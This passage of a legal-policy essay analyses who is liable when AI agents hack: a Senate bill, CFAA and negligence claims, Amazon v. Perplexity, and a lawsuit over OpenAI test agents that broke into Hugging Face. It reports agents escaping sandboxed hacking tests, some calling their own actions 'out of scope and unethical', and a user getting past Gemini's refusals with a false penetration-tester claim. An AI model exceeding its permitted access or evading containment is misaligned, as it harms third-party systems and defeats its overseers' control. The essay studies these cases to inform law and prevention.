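A Senate homeland security subcommittee took up this gap on 30 September 2026 at a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The hearing focused partly on the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). The subcommittee's chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, wanted to know how to hold AI companies responsible for their agents. He had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined to attend.

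The witnesses described two different problems. Kurt Gaudette, of the security company Dragos, spoke about a model that guided an attacker into a water utility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 logins. Existing law covers that attacker. Paul Ohm, the law professor who compared OpenAI's reports to an indictment, focused on cases where no human intended the hacking.

The next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Reports differ on whether they also introduced it. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had. A day later, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reported that they had announced plans to do so, and Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says "announced". No published bill number or official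 text confirms Graham's version. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to start again in the next Congress.

The bill is easy to confuse with Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner introduced his bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The full title of Warner's bill refers to access, gatekeepers and "nondiscriminatory transfer", not to hacking.

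A Chinese-language news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out the main terms of the Hawley–Murphy bill. It summarises foreign coverage, so the bill's exact wording may differ. The bill would amend the CFAA to create criminal and civil liability in two situations:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.

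The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could both bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies.

The operator offence is ambiguous, because an agent has no state of mind in law and so can't be reckless. The bill probably requires the operator to know that he is running an agent and to be reckless about what it might do. This reading fits Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), which says that under Hawley's plan users would be liable for "reckless deployment" and AI firms for "reckless design". The bill might instead require the operator to know that the agent will cause damage, but such an operator would often be guilty already.

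The developer offence, as 葉 describes it, has a negligence standard ("should have known"), so a developer could commit a crime through carelessness, while an operator would have to be reckless.

### Three kinds of case under the bill

The table shows how the more probable reading of the bill would apply to a criminal, a careless company and an AI laboratory. It lists OpenAI and Anthropic separately because their staff knew different things.

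| Case | CFAA today | Operator offence | Developer offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandcampro's botnet in the dental clinic | He is guilty of intentional offences | Adds little | Google is at risk if a jury thinks Gemini should not have believed his cover story |
| A company's agent breaks into a supplier's network | Probably no offence, since nobody intended it | The manager is guilty if she had seen the agent stray before and ran it again without limits | Depends on how readily the model attacks systems that nobody asked it to attack |
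| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No intentional access, on the known facts | Arguable, because responders knew that agents had taken over an internal server | Arguable, because the company removed other safeguards and relied on a sandbox |
| Anthropic's models break into real companies during tests | No intentional access, on the known facts | Unlikely, because staff believed the machines were offline | Arguable, because nobody checked that they were |

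The new law would have little effect on Bandcampro, but it might affect Google. Google's lawyers could point out that Gemini refused to write a self-spreading program and that Bandcampro lied to get its other help. Courts sometimes hold that one person's deliberate act breaks the link between another's carelessness and the harm. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a study mostly of British law, Krook (2026) would allow developers this defence only if the user needed a sophisticated method to defeat good safeguards. Bandcampro's claim to be a penetration tester was not very sophisticated, so Google might not meet that test.

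For the bill's supporters, the clearest gain is that prosecutors could charge a manager at a careless company who ignored earlier warnings, which they can't do today. They still couldn't charge a manager who never thought of the danger. Deciding which company counts as the developer is harder. A supplier may have built the agent by customising another company's model and then hosted it with a cloud provider. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility could fall on any of these companies or on the user, and that the question is even harder when the original model is open-source.

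The laboratories could hardly dispute that they knew about the agents' abilities, since they were running the tests to measure them. They had also deliberately weakened the usual safeguards, so a jury would have to decide whether the remaining protection, mainly the isolation of the test machines, was reasonable. The threat of prosecution would give laboratories a strong reason to check their network connections. It might also lead some to run fewer tests, and a developer that does not test its model may release something dangerous without realising it.

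### How "reasonable safeguards" regulates the technology

Every developer of a leading model knows, or should know, that the model can hack. The knowledge requirement would therefore protect few developers from liability, and most cases would depend on their safeguards.

In Bandcampro's case, jurors would have to decide whether Google should verify that a self-described penetration tester really is one, and how soon it should notice a month of suspicious sessions. In OpenAI's case, they would have to decide whether a hacking test needs live monitoring as well as a sandbox. A regulator writing safety rules for AI would have to answer the same questions, but in advance and for every company. Juries would answer them after an attack, one company at a time, and might disagree with each other.

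The developer offence is therefore partly a technology rule, even though the senators want to put it in a hacking law. It is milder than licensing, because a developer would not need permission to release a model. Hawley's release also refers to liability for "hacking incidents", which suggests that a developer with poor safeguards would not face charges unless its model was involved in a hack. But a cautious company would have to design, test and monitor its models in a way it could later defend to a jury.

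American criminal laws must give people fair warning of what they forbid. The Supreme Court decided in *Nash v. United States* (1913), an antitrust case, that a law can do this and still leave matters of degree to a jury. But judges and juries have not built up a body of decisions on how to contain an AI agent, as they have over more than a century on what counts as reasonable driving.

Official standards could help clarify what counts as reasonable care. Sabin (2026) reported in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that the Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from September 2026, would create security standards for companies to follow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have a year to write guidance on matters such as monitoring agents and keeping tamper-proof logs. A court could then treat a company that followed the guidance as having taken reasonable care.

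English negligence law already takes a similar approach to professionals. Under the *Bolam* test, which Krook discusses, a professional is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of her colleagues accepts, provided the practice is logically defensible. Without this condition, the leading AI laboratories could protect themselves by all adopting the same weak safeguards.

### Objections to the bill and the sponsors' replies

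Some lawyers, including the former Justice Department official Leonard Bailey, want hacking law to stay neutral about technology. Suppose two companies recklessly run automated software on a hospital's network and each crashes it, one with an AI agent and the other with a conventional program that follows fixed rules. Under the bill, only the first company would commit the new offence, even though patients were harmed equally in both cases.

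Congress could avoid this by making reckless access a crime regardless of the tool used. That would be fairer, but it would also expose many more people to prosecution, including security researchers whose ordinary scanning software reaches systems they don't have permission to test.

Vague duties could also discourage useful work. A researcher who builds an agent to find security flaws knows that it can hack. If she publishes it and a criminal uses it, she may have to persuade a jury that her safeguards were reasonable. A company that releases an open-weight model has a bigger problem, because it can't monitor users or stop them from removing the model's refusals. A jury might conclude that the only reasonable safeguard was not to release a model with strong hacking skills, and the offence would then effectively ban such releases.

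More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, 葉 reports. They argue that such models strengthen defence and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this. The British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous material, including help with cyberattacks. This supports Amodei's concern, but American prosecutors would find it hard to punish a Chinese developer, so the bill's duty would fall mainly on American ones.

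Several of Hawley's Republican colleagues worried about this kind of disadvantage. At the hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) had made a broader economic objection to two of Hawley's earlier bills, arguing that they would set back American AI. One of them, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue developers for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In the announcement from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, co-sponsor Dick Durbin said that companies should "keep innovating, but do it responsibly".

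Hawley's main defence of liability is that AI agents are products. He told the hearing that if a company recklessly makes one that crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators also argued civil and criminal liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks. Murphy's press release says developers must put safety first "or Face Prison Time".

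The argument about incentives is sound but incomplete. Executives would want to avoid prison even if their company could never pay for the harm. The comparison with products supports civil liability better than criminal liability, because manufacturers routinely pay for defects but are rarely prosecuted for them, and Ford was acquitted when it was prosecuted.

Hawley also refers to recklessness, which is a higher standard than the "should have known" in the developer offence. The senators could answer much of the criticism about vagueness by writing that word into the bill. OpenAI might still have to defend itself, given the earlier escapes, but a developer that made an honest mistake would not.

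### Strict liability

Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them liable even if they had taken care. According to LaCasse, this liability would cover serious physical injuries and deaths from AI-related cyber incidents, and would also apply to companies that deploy agents. Ohm also suggested a new right under the CFAA to sue over agents' attacks. Victims can already sue over violations of the Act, so the new right would achieve little unless Congress also removed the requirement that a human intended the access.

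Krook would extend strict liability to criminal law. It would apply to users of AI agents, and to people whom agents hire for physical jobs, when the risk is common knowledge. The risk that an agent will escape from a hacking test has probably been common knowledge since the summer of 2026. A company that lost control of its agent during such a test would be guilty even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

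Krook's model is Britain's Animals Act 1971. Under the Act, the keeper of a tiger must pay for injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was. The keeper of a dog is strictly liable only under certain conditions, including that the keeper knew the dog had the dangerous trait that led to the injury. An agent that a laboratory has trained to hack and no longer to refuse requests is fairly close to a tiger. An office assistant that has never misbehaved is more like a dog, and Krook accepts that its user may have no way of knowing it is dangerous.

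But the Animals Act only makes keepers pay damages, while a criminal conviction carries a stigma and possibly prison, which are hard to justify for someone who was not careless. American courts usually presume that Congress wants proof of a guilty mind for serious crimes, though they accept strict liability more readily for public safety offences with light penalties. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem. His fine was $250. Murphy's threat of prison would be much harder to defend without proof of fault.

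For developers, Krook proposes strict liability for "systemic" harms, meaning large and possibly irreversible harms to society as a whole. He compares these to chemical leaks, for which the law can punish a factory without proof of fault. He concedes that researchers have worked for many years on making AI systems resist manipulation, and that people still get past the safeguards. Punishing developers for a failure that nobody can prevent can't make them better at preventing it, though it may persuade them not to release the model.

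### Finding a guilty mind in a company's systems

Krook's other proposal for developers would still require a guilty mind, but courts would look for it in the company's procedures. Australian courts have moved in this direction with an approach called systems intentionality, which lets a judge infer what a company intended from its policies and working practices, without finding one employee who intended it. Krook would treat an AI company with a poor safety culture and no proper testing as reckless.

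This would help in cases like OpenAI's, where different teams each knew some of the facts. The company's decision to run hacking tests without its usual monitors was a working practice that a court could examine directly. It might show that OpenAI accepted a risk of escape, but it would not show that the company wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face, so American prosecutors would still need a new offence based on recklessness.

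To support his case for reform, Krook considers five scenarios with four parties in each, and finds that the party would escape liability in nine of the 20 combinations. In five of those nine, the party is the AI agent itself, which his tables include in every scenario. He rejects punishing agents, so the gap in liability he wants to fill is smaller than it appears from his total.

### Whether bypassing a model's safeguards is a crime

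Krook also suggests punishing users who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, which is often called jailbreaking. This would let the police act before an attack and give users a reason to respect the limits developers set. He acknowledges that it could burden people who jailbreak models for research or other harmless purposes.

The law professor Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that some jailbreaking is already illegal under the CFAA. In his view, a model's restrictions are a gate of the kind the Supreme Court described in *Van Buren*, and a user who deliberately gets past them enters without authorisation and obtains information in the form of the model's answer. Kilovaty compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form to reach records they have no right to see.

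The comparison works best for technical tricks, such as adding a meaningless string of characters that happens to stop the model refusing a request. It is less convincing for Bandcampro, who lied about his job. Even with technical tricks, the user has permission to use the model, and *Van Buren* concerned parts of a computer that are off limits, such as particular files or databases. Malicious code that a model writes on request was not stored in an off-limits folder beforehand. Kilovaty thinks it makes little difference whether the computer stored the information or generated it, but a court could easily disagree.

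Kilovaty himself raises another difficulty. The legal scholar Orin Kerr distinguishes real barriers from speed bumps, and counts only getting past a real barrier as hacking. A safeguard that fails on an ordinary user's second attempt looks like a speed bump. Kilovaty suggests that the law might have to look more at the user's intention and at how dangerous the output is.

He also worries about how to value that output, because its value can decide whether obtaining it is a felony. This matters more for people who jailbreak models out of curiosity than for those who do it in order to hack, since that purpose makes it a felony anyway. Under Kilovaty's theory, people who are merely curious could also be guilty of at least a minor offence, which is a good reason for courts to be cautious about adopting it.

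Neither Kilovaty's theory nor a more generous reading of *Van Buren* would apply to open-weight models, because someone who removes a model's refusals on his own machine has not entered anybody else's computer. Congress would have to create a new offence to punish him, and could protect researchers by requiring an intention to commit a hacking crime. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act already contains a similar offence, which makes it a crime to obtain a program intending to use it for hacking.

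## Lawsuits and state enforcement after an AI-driven intrusion

The victim of an AI-driven break-in can sue for money or for an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) without waiting for a prosecutor. In a civil case, the victim has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. State attorneys general can also take companies to court under consumer-protection laws.

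Suppose a company's security agent strays into the network of a medical parts wholesaler that supplies it and crashes the wholesaler's servers. The wholesaler spends $120,000 on clean-up, with $80,000 going to investigators and $40,000 to rebuilding the servers. It loses another $50,000 in profit while customers can't place orders. One customer, worth $30,000 a year, leaves because it no longer trusts the wholesaler's security. The wholesaler's first-year loss totals $200,000. How much of that it can recover depends on whether the agent belonged to this careless company or to an anonymous criminal who did the same damage on purpose.

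### Suing under the CFAA

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation of the Act sue the violator. The victim must also show one of the harms that can make damage a felony, and the easiest to prove is usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Damage to ten or more computers, which helps prosecutors against botnets, does not count in a private lawsuit, so the owner of one hijacked camera will seldom have a claim.

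The Act defines loss as the reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, plus lost revenue and other costs that result from an interruption of service. The wholesaler's clean-up bill and missed orders fit this definition. The revenue lost from the departing customer probably doesn't, because the customer left over a lack of trust, not because the ordering system was down. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court said the Act's definitions focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. The wholesaler could therefore claim about $170,000. It would have to sue within two years of the intrusion or of discovering the damage, and would normally pay its own lawyers even if it won.

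A civil claim still requires a violation of the Act. In the usual kind of claim, the plaintiff must first show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The criminal did so, but the careless company didn't, and the lower standard of proof in civil cases doesn't remove the need to show intent.

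The wholesaler can't use section 1030(g) against the developer of a badly designed agent either. Since 2001 the section has excluded claims over the negligent design or manufacture of hardware and software. Congress would also have to change that exclusion if it wanted Paul Ohm's proposed right to sue over agents' attacks to cover careless developers.

### Suing for negligence

Negligence is the more natural claim against a careless company, because it doesn't require intent. The wholesaler has to prove that the company owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

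People and companies generally owe a duty to take reasonable care that their own activities don't injure others, and running an AI agent is one of those activities. It is harder to show that a developer owes a duty to the victims of a customer who misuses its model, because American courts don't usually require people to prevent someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim.

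To decide whether the company breached its duty, a court would compare its precautions with those a reasonable company would have taken. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the expected harm the precaution would prevent:

B < P × L

Here L is the size of the loss and P is the amount by which the precaution reduces its probability. Suppose that restricting the agent to the company's own network would have cost $2,000 and cut the chance of this break-in from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is 4% of $200,000, or $8,000, so leaving the agent unrestricted was careless. Juries rarely have such precise figures, and nobody has good estimates yet of how often agents go outside their intended limits.

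The wholesaler must then show that proper care by the company would have prevented the break-in, and that this sort of harm was foreseeable. The company may answer that the wholesaler had left a factory password on its server. In most states, if a jury put a quarter of the blame on the wholesaler, the wholesaler's damages would fall by a quarter. In Alabama and a few other places, any carelessness by the victim that contributed to the harm can defeat the claim.

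The type of harm may be the biggest obstacle for plaintiffs. Under the economic loss rule, a person generally can't recover in negligence for financial loss unaccompanied by physical injury or property damage. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), which local businesses brought after a huge gas leak drove away their customers. Judges worry that without such a limit, one mistake could lead to claims from everyone who indirectly lost money. The rule would probably defeat a claim by a clinic that lost income because it couldn't order parts from the wholesaler.

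The wholesaler itself is in a better position because it can argue that the agent damaged its property by crashing its servers and corrupting its files. Courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. If the agent had only copied the files, the wholesaler might have spent just as much on investigators, but its loss would look purely financial and might be harder to sue over.

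In one exception, *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed employees to sue their employer over stolen personal data although their losses were financial. The employer had required them to hand over the data and then stored it on an internet-connected computer. The wholesaler had no such relationship with the stray agent's operator unless its supply contract created one. That contract might help the wholesaler's case, but it might also cap what the wholesaler can recover.

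| | Careless company | Anonymous criminal |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA claim | Fails, because nobody intended the access | Strong on the facts, for about $170,000 |
| Negligence claim | Good if the court accepts that the servers or data suffered property damage | Adds little, since the attack was deliberate |
| Likely outcome | A settlement or damages, less any share for the wholesaler's own fault | Nothing, unless the wholesaler can identify someone with money |

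The wholesaler could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and try to learn his name from hosting companies. With $170,000 at stake, it could easily spend more on the search than it would collect.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A company that supplies an agent may argue that it did not access the victim's computer, because its customer did. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been litigating this question over Perplexity's Comet browser, which has an AI assistant that can buy goods on Amazon using the customer's own account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Amazon refused permission before Comet's release, and that Perplexity declined to label its traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

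On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. Mondaq reported that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company needed permission from Facebook as well as from Facebook's users. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal, then overturned it on 4 August.

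The appeals judges focused on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions on where to click. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon, so the judges decided that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them calling the assistant "a tool, not a person". Amazon's refusal to give Perplexity access did not matter if Perplexity had never accessed its computers.

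The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could criminalise ordinary customers who asked an assistant to shop for them. They reached the same conclusion under the CDAFA, even though it defines access more broadly, because liability under that law also depends on who accesses a computer or causes the access.

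The ruling is narrow. The judges left open whether a company might be responsible if it had more control over its agent or if its own servers contacted the website. They did not decide whether Amazon could sue Perplexity for a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. They also said Amazon could still enforce its terms of service against its customers.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, agrees with the result but objects to making it depend on which machine sends the request. Many agents now run on the provider's computers, so two assistants could do identical shopping and only one provider would risk breaking the CFAA. Wu would instead presume that an agent carrying out a customer's task has the customer's permission to enter. He draws on agency law, under which someone acting for another has authority to do what the task requires. A website could rebut the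 presumption by showing that the provider used the customer's login for its own purposes, such as collecting data for a separate product.

Wu adds that a criminal law should give fair warning, and that neither the customer nor the provider can easily tell when a website's objection to a tool makes shopping with it count as hacking. But his rule would let a provider ignore a clear refusal from the computer's owner. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman sees a real conflict, because owners need the power to exclude hostile visitors but will also claim more than they need.

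Neither the ruling nor Wu's presumption offers much protection in cases of actual hacking. A customer can't pass on permission he doesn't have, so an agent he sends into a stranger's network is still an intruder. Treating the agent as a tool also makes it easier to attribute the entry to whoever was using it. OpenAI would struggle to use Perplexity's argument because no customer was directing the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

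Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, so the lawsuit continues in the trial court. Amazon filed a revised complaint there on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges, according to The Next Web's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse and accuses Perplexity of misleading a court* (2026).

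### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, in October 2025. It sets no start date, so under California's usual rule for new laws it took effect on 1 January 2026, more than six months before the attack on Hugging Face.

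The section expressly allows defendants to raise other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability and arguments that other people share the blame. The careless company in the wholesaler's case could still try to show that it had restricted the agent properly, that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, or that the factory password contributed to it. The company could not argue that it isn't responsible because the agent decided on its own to enter the wholesaler's network.

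These arguments may differ little in practice. A company could describe at length how inventive its agent was, as long as it presented this as evidence that the break-in was unforeseeable. Judges will have to decide when a foreseeability defence is really the forbidden defence reworded.

AB 316 also doesn't create a new right to sue or make defendants strictly liable. A plaintiff still has to prove every element of another claim, including the defendant's mental state where the law requires one. The statute is therefore most useful in negligence cases, where the company's own carelessness is enough.

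### The lawsuit against OpenAI

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026 over the hacking of Hugging Face (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST is trying to use AB 316 in the case. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the complaint in detail, including LASST's allegation that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

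LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the CDAFA by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, or causing that access. It also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", the California law's term for malicious code. The CDAFA lets the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data sue, but LASST is neither. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws.

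To sue OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, LASST must show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI may reply that briefing people on AI safety is LASST's ordinary work. Private plaintiffs can't obtain damages under that law, and LASST is asking mainly for an injunction and its legal fees.

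The required mental state remains difficult to prove. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's staff knew about earlier escapes, but that does not show they knew agents were inside Hugging Face. The complaint also quotes an investigation by the AI testing organisation METR, which found that some agents described their actions in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". This would prove that the company acted knowingly only if a court treated the agents' awareness as OpenAI's own.

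AB 316 doesn't fill this gap, because OpenAI can say that it didn't know about the access without saying that the AI alone caused the harm. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so LASST may have to persuade the court that its staff spent time on briefings because of an AI system.

The proposed injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. If the court reads "knowingly" narrowly, the order would not cover another accidental break-in. Requiring live monitoring of hacking tests would do more to prevent one, but the judge would then be writing safety rules for an AI laboratory.

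OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit", and the court had not ruled by early October. Hugging Face would be a much stronger plaintiff, since it owns the systems and paid for the clean-up. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group went ahead with the suit because Hugging Face had not acted, which he attributed to "structural reasons". A company that works with AI laboratories may not want to sue one, and neither negligence law nor the CDAFA can force it to.

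### State attorneys general

An attorney general can act when the victim chooses not to. In early August 2026, a group of states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that it could test safely. The letter was not a court order, so OpenAI would not automatically be in contempt of court if it refused. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Arámburo and Khanna, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised to give the authorities a technical report, which it published on 26 August. The company also said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems.

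Alabama, one of the states behind the letter, went further on 24 August, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena (a legally enforceable demand for documents and information). According to his office's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws. The office did not accuse OpenAI of a hacking offence in the announcement, and Alabama had not announced a lawsuit at that stage.

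A state subpoena can be valuable even if no lawsuit follows, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about who saw which warning, and a private victim normally has to sue before it can demand such records. Alabama will find it harder to show deception, because consumer-protection laws mostly deal with how businesses treat customers, and this attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model and hit another company. The state would have a better case if it found that OpenAI had assured the public its testing was secure while its staff knew it was not.

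Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, before the break-in, partly under its own law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. In his complaint, the Florida Attorney General says his office can enforce that law in the public interest. On 28 September he asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as Bot Mutiny reported. If he succeeds, a judge would impose a technology rule on one company through a consumer-protection case.

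California's attorney general could bring the claim that LASST is attempting, and he would not have to show any injury to his office. The Unfair Competition Law also lets him seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. He would still have to prove that OpenAI knowingly violated the CDAFA, unless he based the case on an unfair or deceptive practice.

### What insurance could add

The wholesaler's best protection against an anonymous criminal may be its own cyber insurance. A typical policy pays for investigators, repairs and some of the income lost during an interruption, up to a limit and after a deductible. It pays whether or not anyone finds the attacker. Insurance by itself does not deter the attacker, who pays nothing.

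Insurance can do more when a careless company is responsible. After paying the wholesaler, its insurer can usually take over the wholesaler's claim and sue the company, a process called subrogation. An insurer has lawyers and handles many such claims, so it may sue when a small business would give up. The company's own liability insurer may also require it to restrict its agents' permissions and keep proper logs.

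Insurers need to estimate the risk before they can price it. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A company whose policy contains one may have no cover for an AI agent that acts outside its instructions unless it also buys cyber or specialist AI insurance.

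Governments could require operators of powerful agents to carry insurance, as they require drivers to do. That would help victims when the operator is a small company that couldn't pay damages. It would not help much with criminals, who wouldn't buy the insurance and couldn't claim on it for deliberate attacks. Very large attacks are also hard to insure, because one flaw in widely used software could produce thousands of claims at once. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies.

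### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict civil liability, the wholesaler would not have to prove that the company was careless, but it would still have to prove that the company's agent caused the break-in. Lawmakers would also have to decide which losses to cover. If they kept the economic loss rule, a victim whose files an agent had only copied might still recover nothing.

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. To qualify, an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common use. A laboratory that tests hacking agents on a network connected to a hospital might qualify. An office agent that accidentally gets into a wholesaler's order system probably would not, because the risk is mostly financial and many businesses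 use such agents.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, imposes strict liability for defective products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

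The directive would not help the wholesaler, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the victim does not use exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss. A family whose photographs a defective AI agent erased could recover the cost of restoring them, but the directive would not apply if the agent had only copied them.

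When a criminal exploits a defect in a product, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by pointing out that a third party contributed to the damage. If an attacker used a security flaw in a home assistant to wipe its owner's files, the owner could claim the full loss from the manufacturer and leave it to pursue the attacker. It is less clear whether a model that works as designed is defective because it helped a criminal attack a stranger. That would depend on how much safety the public is entitled to expect from the model.

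The Hugging Face attack would fall outside the directive even if it happened after 9 December, because the victim was a company. Manufacturers are also not liable for products they have not put on the market or into service, and OpenAI would probably qualify for that defence because its test model was unreleased. European businesses must instead rely on contracts and national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

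## Identifying the operator and bringing them before a court

A business may have a strong case against the criminal who crashed its servers but be unable to pursue it, because nobody has identified him or because he is somewhere a court can't reach. AI agents make attackers harder to identify in some ways and easier in others. They make little difference to whether a court can reach an attacker, which depends mostly on where he lives and what his government is willing to do.

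### From an infected device to a name

An infected device seldom reveals who controls it, but it usually has to contact a command server for instructions. Investigators can watch its traffic to find the server's address, then get a warrant to copy the server's contents. The copy may include a list of victims and the internet addresses from which the operator logged in. Those addresses often belong to a privacy service or to another hijacked device, so investigators also ask who paid for the server and which email account was used to rent it.

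Federal agents used company records to identify Ethan Foltz, who has agreed to plead guilty over the Rapper Bot botnet. KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2025 that they traced a control server to an internet company in Arizona and found that the customer had paid through PayPal. PayPal's records led them to a Gmail account, and Google's records showed that the account's owner kept searching for news about Rapper Bot.

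Cryptocurrency makes payments harder to trace, but many cryptocurrencies record every transaction publicly, and an exchange that converts them to cash may have checked the customer's identity. In the case of Searzhudin Aktulaev, a Russian accused of infecting freelance workers' computers, American prosecutors say virtual currency paid for the command domains. According to CBN's *Russian national arrested in Cyprus has been indicted in US*, thousands of infected machines contacted a domain hosted in the United States, where investigators found a database of victims. An email account used in the scheme contained a shared document with stolen logins and personal details.

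The name on an account doesn't prove who was using it, because criminals share accounts and steal them. The best evidence, such as the password to the command server or the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet, is often on the suspect's own devices. Police usually get those devices only when they arrest the suspect.

An AI agent can make the command server less reliable as evidence. Bandcampro's agent had a replacement server running in six minutes, and Hugging Face found that the agents attacking it kept moving their command system between public services. Even with a quick warrant, investigators may copy a server that the attacker has already left. Investigators also compare the code and language used in different attacks, looking for familiar programming habits or mistakes typical of Russian speakers. These clues are less useful when a model writes the code and the phishing emails.

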